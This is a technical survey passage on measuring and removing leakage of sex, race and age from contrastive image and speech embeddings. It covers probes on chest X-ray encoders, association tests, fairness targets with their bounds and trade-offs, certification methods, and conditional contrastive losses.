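Published confidence intervals are worth a quick check. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.92, with an interval of 0.91 to 0.93, for predicting sex from 480 chest X-rays balanced by sex. A standard approximation for 240 men and 240 women gives about 0.89 to 0.95, so the published interval looks too narrow.

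Showing that an embedding does *not* leak an attribute takes more data than showing that it does. A score statistically indistinguishable from 50% is weak evidence that there is no leakage, because any probe can achieve that on a small enough test set. The auditor should decide in advance how much leakage is tolerable and check that the probe's whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is a balanced accuracy of 52%, the test needs about 1,200 people in each group, even when the probe scores exactly 50%.

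### What probes found in chest X-ray encoders

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, the 2025 study that found performance gaps between age groups, also shows how much the choice of probe matters. It covers six encoders trained on X-rays paired with radiology reports. The researchers split the embeddings by patient, tuned each probe on a validation set, and obtained these AUCs with a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer (MLP) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN):

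| Encoder | Sex: linear | Sex: MLP | Sex: k-NN | Race: linear | Race: MLP | Race: k-NN | Age: linear | Age: MLP | Age: k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Biovil | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
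| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

With only a linear probe, an auditor would have concluded that MedCLIP barely encodes sex, but the neural network reached 0.94. For race, the linear probe scored close to chance on Biovil (0.45) and Biovil-t (0.54), while the neural network scored 0.70 and 0.67. On MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP, the linear probe did about as well as the network. The table has no confidence intervals, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

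The researchers also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis and saw no separation by sex, race or age. Such a plot keeps only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, sex can be easy to predict from directions that add very little to the total variation. The researchers found that the average embeddings of different patient groups differed by small amounts spread over many dimensions.

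A probe's score is a lower limit on what someone could recover from an encoder, so a low score doesn't show that the attribute is absent. Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero, using images from the same hospital collection, MIMIC-CXR, as the test in the table. Their linear probe reached an AUC of 0.92 for sex, compared with 0.75 for the linear probe in the table. The encoder was the same, so the difference must come from how the teams trained their probes and chose their images. The best of several probes gives the most useful lower limit.

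A linear probe can detect attributes that radiologists struggle to see, so inspecting the images cannot replace it. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience, to judge sex, age and race from the same 480 X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. The linear probe reached 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

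These scores don't measure whether a classifier relies on the attribute. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both leakage and reliance on six frozen encoders. For each of 24 patient characteristics, Kim and colleagues subtracted the part of the embedding that the characteristic predicts linearly, retrained linear classifiers for ten X-ray findings, and recorded how much the AUC fell. Linear probes predicted sex with an average AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the association between characteristic and finding: heart failure often occurs with fluid in the lungs, while sex has little to do with most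 of the ten findings. Their method removes only linear information, so a nonlinear classifier might still use sex.

### Other instruments and what they miss

**Attribute-inference attacks.** An attribute-inference attack is a probe that uses only what a specified attacker is assumed to have. Typically, this is the released embeddings, plus other people's embeddings with known attributes to train the probe on. The result is easier to relate to a real threat, but it holds only for the attacker described. An attacker who already had another scan of the same patient, labelled with their sex, could match the two scans instead of training a probe.

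**Association tests.** These measure whether an encoder places images of some groups closer to images of certain ideas. Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan introduced the Image Embedding Association Test in 2021, adapting a test for word embeddings that itself derives from a psychological test of implicit bias. It compares four sets of images, for example men (X), women (Y), offices (A) and homes (B). For each image t of a person, the test computes

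$$s(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b)$$

which is positive if t lies closer to the offices than to the homes. The strength of the association is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{t\in X\cup Y}s(t)}$$

The test then reassigns the images at random between X and Y, up to 10,000 times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. The sets contain 3 to 55 images. With three images each in X and Y, only 20 assignments are possible, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05.

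Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, found a more serious problem. The test detected many biases in untrained networks with random weights. They scrambled the pixels of the images in X and Y for 13 of these biases, which destroys everything except the distribution of pixel values, and 11 remained. Images chosen to represent pleasant things tend to be brighter than those chosen for unpleasant things, so a difference in brightness can register as an association between skin colour and pleasantness. The test can also miss leakage entirely, because an encoder that separates men from women perfectly shows no association if offices and homes are equally close to both.

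**Nearest-neighbour composition.** The auditor finds the images most similar to a given one and counts how many show women. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) applies this to pictures of people at work whose gender is unclear, using a small gallery of clearly gendered images. Florists and preschool teachers had about 70–80% female neighbours, and construction workers almost none. The method is useful for auditing image search because the neighbours are close to what a search would return. The percentages are meaningful only relative to the share of women in the gallery. According to the paper, its embeddings are also highly anisotropic (they vary much more in some directions than in others), so distances may be a poor guide to gender even after correction. Neighbours can also miss much of the leakage, as the race columns of the X-ray table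 show.

**Mutual information.** A probe also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the embedding h and the attribute, apart from sampling error:

$$I(h;A) \ge H(A) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

L is the probe's average log loss on new people. With two equally common groups, H(A) is 0.69 nats, so a loss of 0.40 shows that the embedding carries at least 0.29 nats about gender. A low estimate may again just reflect a weak probe. The true value can overstate what a practical probe could extract, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. Reversibly scrambling an embedding leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if no practical probe can recover the attribute afterwards. Mutual information is also an average over everyone, so it can be small even when the embedding completely reveals who belongs to a rare group.

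### Do contrastive encoders leak more than others?

The contrastive loss rewards an encoder for learning gender, but other kinds of training may do so too. The best-known evidence that contrastive encoders leak more comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (He and Zhang, 2021), which compared SimCLR encoders with networks trained on labels. On UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 face photographs, the task was to classify gender, and the attacker tried to infer race, recorded in five categories. The attack was right for 70.1% of people with the contrastive encoder and 42.2% with the supervised network. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 42.1%, so the attack got essentially nothing from the supervised network. Accuracy on gender was similar, at 85.8% for the contrastive encoder and 87.5% for the supervised network.

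The gap is large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The contrastive encoders were first trained on 100,000 extra unlabelled images that were not used to train the supervised networks. And a network trained only to separate men from women need not retain any other information, so it would be a poor general-purpose encoder. A supervised network trained to recognise hundreds of categories might well leak more. He and Zhang also found the opposite pattern for membership inference, an attack that infers whether an image was in the training data. On STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the attack was right 62.0% of the time for a contrastive model and 81.0% for a supervised one, compared with 50% for guessing.

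In 2022, Sirotkin and colleagues used 39 association tests to compare 11 self-supervised encoders that shared an architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet). At a significance threshold of 0.01, the contrastive encoders each showed between 8 and 12 biases. An encoder trained to predict how an image had been rotated showed none, and one trained by clustering showed 2. A permutation test comparing five contrastive encoders with five others gave a p-value of 0.045. This is modest evidence that contrastive encoders are more biased, and it relies on an association test that also finds biases in untrained networks. One non-contrastive encoder, trained to predict the relative position of two image patches, was among the most biased. It was also among the least accurate, so accuracy didn't explain the differences. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*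 (2023), models trained on the same data sometimes had opposite biases, and architecture and size mattered as well as the training objective.

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, adapted SimCLR to medical and behavioural time series and found that self-supervision made decisions fairer. They measured fairness by dividing one group's rate (of positive predictions or of errors) by another's and taking the distance from 1. For predicting deaths in hospital, the average distance was 0.24 with supervised training and 0.21 with self-supervised pretraining, a 13% improvement. For detecting depression, it fell by about a quarter, from 0.23 to 0.17, but this means little because both models were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.52. There was no difference for telling sleep from waking.

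These results concern disparity, so they don't contradict He and Zhang's. Yfantidou and colleagues found that the most typical patients of different demographic groups lay 70% further apart in the self-supervised embeddings. This hints at more leakage, but raw distances also grow if the embeddings are larger, and only a probe could distinguish the two explanations. Their fairest models were also fine-tuned, with just one layer frozen. With the whole encoder frozen, the ratio of positive predictions between the sexes in the hospital task was 1.92, compared with 1.26 for supervised training and 1.16 for the fine-tuned model. For age, the frozen encoder came closest to parity, at 1.05. Yang and colleagues' self-supervised X-ray model had smaller gaps between groups than a supervised one on images from the hospital where it was trained, but generally larger gaps on images from elsewhere.

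The newest comparisons don't give a simple ranking of training losses by leakage. In the brain-scan tests by Bajar and colleagues, the encoder that leaked sex the most used a contrastive loss, but so did the two that leaked it the least on MIRIAD, with balanced accuracies of 69.5% and 77.9%. The encoder at 77.9% and the leakiest one both learn by matching altered views of the same scan, but one takes whole 3D volumes and has 512-dimensional embeddings, while the other takes 2D slices and has 2,048-dimensional embeddings. On chest X-rays, Askari and Golnari's linear probes predicted sex less well from BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style image-text encoder, than from the self-distilled DINOv2. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training one architecture on one dataset with several losses and probing each encoder. Sirotkin and colleagues came close to this, but they used association tests instead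 of probes.

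## How to decide which dependence to remove

A probe can show that embeddings reveal gender, but the engineer still has to decide which dependence on gender to remove. An embedding that suits an employer who wants to hire men and women at similar rates may not suit a hospital that wants to diagnose both equally well.

### Five possible targets

In the formulas below, h is the embedding, A the sensitive attribute, Y the true label for some task and Ŷ a classifier's prediction. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

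The strictest target is an embedding that carries no information about A:

$$h \perp A$$

If embeddings are independent of gender, they have the same distribution for men and women. *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines a fair contrastive encoder this way and shows that linear classifiers trained on its frozen embeddings satisfy demographic parity. This suits hiring, where regulators may compare selection rates directly. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the US employment regulator's 80% rule as an example.

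A weaker target allows the embedding to reveal A, but only as far as the task label already does:

$$h \perp A \mid Y$$

An engineer can make the embeddings of men and women have the same distribution among patients with a collapsed lung, and also among patients without one. Any classifier that predicts collapsed lung from these embeddings alone then has the same true-positive and false-positive rates for both sexes. This suits a diagnosis that is more common in one sex, but it requires diagnostic labels, which contrastive pretraining doesn't use.

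It also works badly for an encoder with many uses. Suppose an embedding allows a perfect classifier for each of two different tasks on the same people. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that the embedding can guarantee equalised odds for every classifier on both tasks only if the groups have equal base rates (shares of positive labels) in both. This is because someone can use the perfect classifier for one task to predict the labels of the other.

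The third target restricts a particular classifier and leaves the embedding alone:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

This is equalised odds for that classifier. It suits a hospital that trains and tunes its own diagnostic model and doesn't share the embeddings.

Counterfactual invariance concerns individuals. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(a) for the input that would have existed if the attribute had been a and everything else had stayed fixed. They require a predictor f to satisfy

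$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$$

for all values a and a′. A natural case is a program that rates the sentiment of a sentence, whose answer shouldn't change when "he" becomes "she". For a portrait the requirement is much vaguer, because someone has to decide whether hair and clothing change along with gender.

Nobody observes both versions of a real person, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can test. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes marks on an X-ray, an invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ A | Y. If the input causes the label, and A and Y are linked by a common cause but not by how the sample was selected, it must satisfy f(X) ⊥ A. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information without producing invariance, and even the right condition is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it.

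The last target is protection against someone who wants to infer A. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, compare the best attacker who has the embedding and the task label with the best attacker who has only the label:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2\frac{\Pr[\hat A(h,Y)=A]}{\Pr[\hat A(Y)=A]}$$

If an attacker can guess sex correctly 60% of the time from the diagnosis alone, and 90% of the time with the embedding as well, the attacker gains log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.58 bits. This measure suits a hospital that sends embeddings to an outside company. It doesn't cover the risk of membership inference.

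### What an attacker's accuracy guarantees

The accuracy of the best possible attacker limits how unequal any downstream classifier's decisions can be. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of embeddings for men and women. A yes-or-no classifier says yes to the embeddings in some region S, so its demographic parity gap is |P₁(S) − P₀(S)|. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest such difference over all regions:

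$$|P_1(S)-P_0(S)| \le \sup_{R}|P_1(R)-P_0(R)| = d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

An attacker who answers "woman" in region R and "man" elsewhere has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\big[P_1(R) + 1 - P_0(R)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_1(R)-P_0(R)\big]$$

The best attacker chooses R to make the last bracket as large as possible, which is the total variation distance. If b is that attacker's balanced accuracy, then b = ½ + ½d_TV, and

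$$\text{demographic parity gap} \le d_{TV}(P_0,P_1) = 2b-1$$

If b = 0.70 because the best attacker correctly identifies 70% of men and 70% of women, a classifier that hires everyone the attacker classifies as a man will hire 70% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap can therefore reach 0.40, though most classifiers will have a smaller one because they are trained for some other goal. Applying the same argument separately to people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1 gives limits on the gaps in false-positive and true-positive rates, respectively.

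The guarantee covers only the population in which b was measured. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer, there is a population in which its demographic parity gap is close to 1. For example, suppose embeddings encode work experience, which is equally distributed among men and women in the original data. If a job advert then attracts experienced men and inexperienced women, a classifier that selects for experience will choose mostly men. Changing only the ratio of men to women would not alter the gap, because the gap compares rates within each group.

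### Probes and certificates

A probe gives only a lower estimate of b. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 55% shows that some classifier could have a gap of 0.10, but the best possible attacker might reach 70%, which would make b 0.40. That attacker would compare how likely an embedding is among men and among women, and nobody can compute those likelihoods exactly for an ordinary neural encoder.

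Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid this problem by allowing only a small number of different embeddings. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same embedding, so counting is enough to find the best attacker. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fall into three cells:

| Cell | Men | Women | Attacker's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | man |
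| 2 | 300 | 300 | either |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | woman |

An attacker who answers "man" for everyone in the second cell correctly identifies 800 men and 400 women, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. No classifier can therefore have a gap above 0.20 on these people. FARE extends the bound to new people from the same population by replacing the counts with the unfavourable ends of confidence intervals and adding a margin for uncertainty about the cell sizes. The certificate holds with 95% confidence for every classifier.

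Heritage Health is a table of patient data, with age as the sensitive attribute. One classifier trained on FARE's embeddings of this data had a measured gap of 26.2%, below the certified limit of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same embeddings, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below the limit.

The method can't certify a SimCLR encoder as it stands, because almost every photograph gets a different embedding. An engineer could replace each embedding with the nearest of a few cluster centres and certify those, but this would throw away most of the detail that makes the encoder useful. Jovanović and colleagues tried using clusters as cells and warn that clustering without regard to fairness probably gives a poor trade-off.

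Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. It trains an encoder and an attacker on one part of the data, then uses held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap the attacker achieves. If this bound exceeds the user's limit, FRG returns no encoder. In tests on three tables of personal data, FRG kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. Most of the older methods broke the limit more often on new data, even when they had met it on validation data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted.

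FRG's smaller limits come with a weaker guarantee because the proof assumes the best possible attacker, while Luo and colleagues use a trained neural network. If that network is weaker than the best attacker, the limit can be too low, however much data they hold out. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee for embeddings that are nearly independent of A given the task label, with an extra allowance for yes-or-no decisions. The guarantee covers only a restricted class of smooth classifiers, so a recipient who wants to discriminate can use one outside that class.

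### What parity costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate how many errors demographic parity forces a classifier to make when base rates differ. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women in the data are qualified for a job, and a classifier selects the same share r of each. If r is 40%, it must reject at least 10% of all the men wrongly and select at least 10% of all the women wrongly. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and r, so

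$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1 \ge |0.5-r|+|0.3-r| \ge 0.2$$

The two error rates must sum to at least 0.2, and at least one group must have an error rate of 0.1 or more. A better encoder can't avoid this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier reaches its decisions. If the classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the sum must be at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity gap. Combining this with the limit of 2b − 1 gives

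$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0-p_1| - (2b-1)$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, hiding gender forces no errors until b falls below 0.60. At b = 0.55 the error rates must sum to at least 0.1.

Real classifiers make errors anyway, so the first steps towards parity can cost little. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. A penalty in training discouraged the network from encoding gender:

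| Penalty weight | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed most of the gap in decisions and added 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. Although decisions became more equal, the difference between men's and women's error rates hardly moved, at 0.115 without the penalty and 0.112 with the largest one.

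The theorem counts a prediction as an error when it differs from the recorded label. If the labels are past hiring decisions that favoured men, selecting an equally capable woman may count as an error. When the labels are reliable diagnoses, the errors are missed illnesses and false alarms.

Equalised odds doesn't force errors in this way, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires only equal overall error rates. But accuracy parity can hold even when the errors are missed illnesses in one group and false alarms in the other. When base rates are equal, the criteria don't conflict, and *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that one embedding can then satisfy seven of them exactly.

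### When the task needs the attribute

Sometimes the task label determines the attribute. Speaker verification, for example, checks whether two recordings come from the same person. If an embedding identifies each speaker exactly, the best attacker, who has labelled recordings of every speaker, can match a new recording to its speaker and read off the gender, reaching b = 1. It is more realistic to aim to hide gender from an attacker who has never heard the speaker.

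Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, tried this on embeddings from a speaker-recognition network. The AUC of a sex classifier trained on the original embeddings fell from 0.99 on those embeddings to 0.55 on the altered ones. The equal error rate for verification (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) rose from 1.72% to 2.36%. That increase is small, but the attack was also weak, and Noé and colleagues warn that a new classifier trained on altered embeddings might still recover sex. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* reports that the directions that carry identity in its SimCLR speaker encoders often overlap with those that carry gender, and that both removal methods it tested made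 verification worse.

A label can also give information about an attribute without determining it, as the diagnosis of a collapsed lung did about chest tubes. Stadler and colleagues call this "fundamental leakage" and found it between the label "attractive" and perceived gender in a set of face photographs.

They also prove that, if no example's label is completely certain, any embedding useful for the task must leak something beyond the label. The leaked information can concern any property of the input, so the theorem doesn't imply that gender or race must leak. In their experiments with 12 facial attributes, suppressing the attribute that leaked most always left another attribute on which the attacker's gain was larger than the network's gain on its own task. An engineer who removes gender should therefore probe again for age and race.

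In medicine, full independence from age may be possible but harmful. If a disease affects 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, a classifier that flags both groups equally often must have error rates in the two groups that sum to at least 0.25, and some of those errors may leave illness untreated. Jovanović and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on Heritage Health by predicting five groups of medical conditions. When they tightened the allowed gap between age groups from 0.20 to 0.05, FARE's best accuracy fell from 74.4% to 69.5% on the worst-affected task and from 79.3% to 78.7% on the least affected. A separate test is needed to tell whether a classifier uses age as a shortcut or responds to changes that ageing and disease share.

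### Remove the attribute or correct the decisions

The case for removal is strongest when the encoder's builder can't control how the embeddings are used. Qi and colleagues point out that correcting each downstream classifier means repeating the work for every task and collecting sensitive attributes for every labelled dataset. A well-known correction that adjusts a classifier's predictions also needs each person's sensitive attribute at prediction time, and Zhao and Gordon note that this attribute is often unavailable. No later correction protects privacy once an attacker has the embeddings.

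Removing a dependence can also improve performance on the task. Tsai and colleagues argue that a speech recogniser should not depend on who is speaking, partly for privacy and partly because it has to work for new speakers.

The case for keeping the attribute is that a well-meaning user may need it to be fair. Suppose a blood marker indicates disease above a level of 5 in men and above 3 in women. A classifier given the patient's sex can diagnose everyone correctly. Without it, a threshold of 5 misses ill women with levels between 3 and 5, while a threshold of 3 produces false alarms for men in that range. Removing sex from the representation therefore creates a gap in error rates between men and women.

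Lechner and colleagues show that a feature's effect on fairness depends on the goal of the person using the embedding. If the user wants to discriminate, an extra feature can only increase the worst unfairness they can achieve. If they want a fair and accurate classifier, it can only add options. If they care only about accuracy, the feature can make the result more or less fair depending on the other features, even when the feature itself is unrelated to group membership.

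These arguments favour removal when the builder can't supervise the recipients of the embeddings, and correction when one team controls the task, has the attribute data and can monitor errors. A hospital may need both approaches, with full embeddings for its own diagnoses and altered ones for outside companies.

| Purpose | Target | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar selection rates, whoever builds the classifier | h ⊥ A | Upper limit on b; a probe gives only a lower estimate |
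| Equal error rates on one known task, whoever builds the classifier | h ⊥ A given Y | Attackers' balanced accuracy within each task label |
| Equal error rates for a classifier the team controls | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y | Equalised odds gap |
| The same decision if only the attribute changed | f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) | Change in prediction between edited pairs |
| Keeping the attribute private from recipients | Little gain beyond what Y reveals | Success of newly trained attackers, with and without the embedding |

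## Choosing which examples are pushed apart

An engineer training a new encoder can remove the reward for encoding gender by giving each anchor only negatives of the same gender. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues turned this idea into a method called conditional contrastive learning.

### One group per batch

Their main loss, C-InfoNCE (conditional InfoNCE), compares people only within a group. Training raises the left-hand side of

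$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i,a)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(x_i,y_j,a)}}\right]\le I(x;y\mid A)$$

Here a is a value of the attribute A, such as "female", sampled according to its frequency in the data. The batch holds N positive pairs (x, y), all with that value, and the anchor's negatives come from the other pairs. The score f is again cosine similarity divided by the temperature, but the projection head now also takes a as input.

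The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It leaves out H(A), the attribute's own contribution to I(x; y), which is 0.69 of the 5.55 nats in the example with 256 candidates.

Giving a to the projection head makes the network more complex, so Tsai and colleagues also propose WeaC-InfoNCE (weak-conditional InfoNCE). It uses the same batches but a score f(x, y) that ignores a:

$$\text{WeaC-InfoNCE}\le D_{KL}\big(P_{xy}\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[P_{x\mid a}P_{y\mid a}]\big)\le I(x;y\mid A)$$

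The middle term measures how much true pairs differ from pairs drawn at random within groups. It equals the conditional mutual information when the anchor reveals A exactly, and can be smaller otherwise. WeaC-InfoNCE cannot exceed C-InfoNCE, because C-InfoNCE can also use scores that ignore a.

The simpler loss, WeaC-InfoNCE, may slightly reward encoding gender. Beards help to tell men apart but are nearly useless for telling women apart, so a projection head works better if its input indicates which group it is comparing. C-InfoNCE supplies this information through *a*, but in WeaC-InfoNCE it can come only from the embedding.

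For speech, where A was the speaker's identity, Tsai and colleagues built the batches as follows:

1. Use the dataset's metadata to list each speaker's recordings.
2. Pick one speaker and draw a batch of recordings by that speaker alone.
3. Make each positive pair from an earlier and a later moment of the same recording.
4. Take the negatives from the speaker's other recordings.
5. Calculate the loss and update the encoder.
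6. Pick another speaker and repeat.

C-InfoNCE also feeds the scoring network the speaker's ID number, written as eight binary digits. If the data were photographs and the sensitive attribute were gender, the program would pick either men or women at step 2 and use two views of the same photograph as the positive pair.

### What conditioning removed

The speech data were 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, with 251 speakers. After training, Tsai and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted linear classifiers for phonemes (speech sounds) and speakers:

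| Loss | What a batch has in common | Phoneme accuracy | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Nothing | 63.6% | 93.4% |
| C-InfoNCE | Speaker | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| WeaC-InfoNCE | Speaker | 63.8% | 72.0% |
| C-InfoNCE | Recording | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| WeaC-InfoNCE | Recording | 64.2% | 72.3% |

Conditioning on the speaker made speakers harder to identify and slightly improved phoneme recognition, presumably because the encoder could no longer match recordings by voice. Taking all negatives from the anchor's own recording worked about as well (last two rows) and needs no speaker labels, since each recording has only one speaker.

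An accuracy of 71.2% is still heavy leakage, because guessing among 251 equally common speakers would be right 0.4% of the time. Identifying a speaker takes 7.97 bits, and an embedding that allows 71.2% accuracy must contain at least 4.8 of them. This bound comes from Fano's inequality, which uses the error rate to limit how much information can be missing. A nonlinear probe might recover more.

The second experiment used Adult, a table of US census records. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and A was gender. The positive pair was a person's record and its embedding, and the negatives were embeddings of other people of the same gender. C-InfoNCE had a demographic parity gap of 0.06 and an AUC for income of 0.69, compared with 0.23 and 0.62 for InfoNCE.

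However, every run, including the one with InfoNCE, had a separate constraint that limited the mutual information between the embedding and gender to 0.1, so the experiment shows only what conditioning adds to that constraint. The constraint is loose. If 72% of men and 28% of women have some yes-or-no feature, that feature carries about 0.1 nats of information about gender, and a classifier that used it would have a parity gap of 0.44. L-MIFR, an older method with the same two goals, reconstructs the record from the embedding and the person's gender. It reached a gap of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.68, so the contrastive version barely improved on it. On German Credit, a table of loan applicants with age as the attribute, C-InfoNCE halved the gap from 0.04 to 0.02, but the test set had only 100 people.

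Using negatives from the same group can also make an encoder more accurate if group membership is a shortcut. Tsai and colleagues trained one encoder on three image collections at once and treated the collection as the attribute. With ordinary negatives, mixing the collections lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 91.1%, perhaps because the encoder could reject many negatives just by recognising their collection. Drawing each batch from a single collection raised accuracy to 93.5% with C-InfoNCE and 94.2% with WeaC-InfoNCE.

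### Why proxies survive

Same-group negatives remove the reward for encoding gender, but they don't penalise an encoder that encodes it anyway. They also leave some reward for encoding proxies, because proxies vary within each group. In the earlier example, where hair length correctly indicates gender for 90% of people, a batch of women contains 90% with long hair and 10% with short hair. Knowing hair length still lowers the loss by 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 in a mixed batch. This smaller reward can still lead the encoder to learn hair length, which a probe can then use to predict gender.

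The engineer could hold hair length constant as well, but would first have to recognise it as a proxy and label it. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always easy to know which variables to condition on. Each added variable also splits the data into smaller groups. In their experiment on the Heritage Health patient data, nine age bands and two genders already made 18 groups.

### Ages, colours and rare groups

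Conditioning becomes impractical when few people share the same attribute value. A dataset may contain only a handful of 80-year-olds, and a continuous attribute may never take the same value twice. Sorting people into age bands is one remedy. In 2022, Tsai and colleagues proposed another, CCL-K (conditional contrastive learning with kernel), which draws an ordinary mixed batch and gives more weight to negatives whose attribute is close to the anchor's.

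A kernel, in this context, is a function that measures how similar two attribute values are. For a batch of b people, let K be the table of these similarities. CCL-K turns it into a table of weights,

$$W=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}K$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The loss for anchor i is then

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}+(b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b}W_{ji}\,e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}$$

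The weighted sum estimates the score that a typical negative with the anchor's own attribute value would get.

Take a batch of three people aged 80, 75 and 30. Let the similarity of two ages d years apart be exp(−d²/200), and set λ to 1. Rounded to two decimals,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.88&0\\0.88&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.38&0.27&0\\0.27&0.38&0\\0&0&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

When the 80-year-old is the anchor, the 75-year-old gets a weight of 0.27, the 30-year-old gets almost none, and the remaining 0.38 goes to the anchor's own second view. The encoder therefore gains a little from distinguishing an 80-year-old from a 75-year-old, but nothing from distinguishing an 80-year-old from a 30-year-old.

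The third column shows a limit of the method. Nobody else in the batch is close in age to the 30-year-old, so that person's own positive gets all the weight. The fraction in the loss is then 1/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1/2 whatever the encoder outputs, so the encoder learns nothing from this anchor. The kernel lets the method use people of similar ages in place of exact matches, but for rare ages, finding such people in the batch requires large batches in practice.

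Tsai and colleagues tested CCL-K on ColorMNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, with the colour as the sensitive attribute. They measured leakage by training a linear model to predict the colour from the embedding, so a larger error means less leakage. The error rose from 48.8 with InfoNCE to 64.7 with CCL-K, and digit classification accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.4%.

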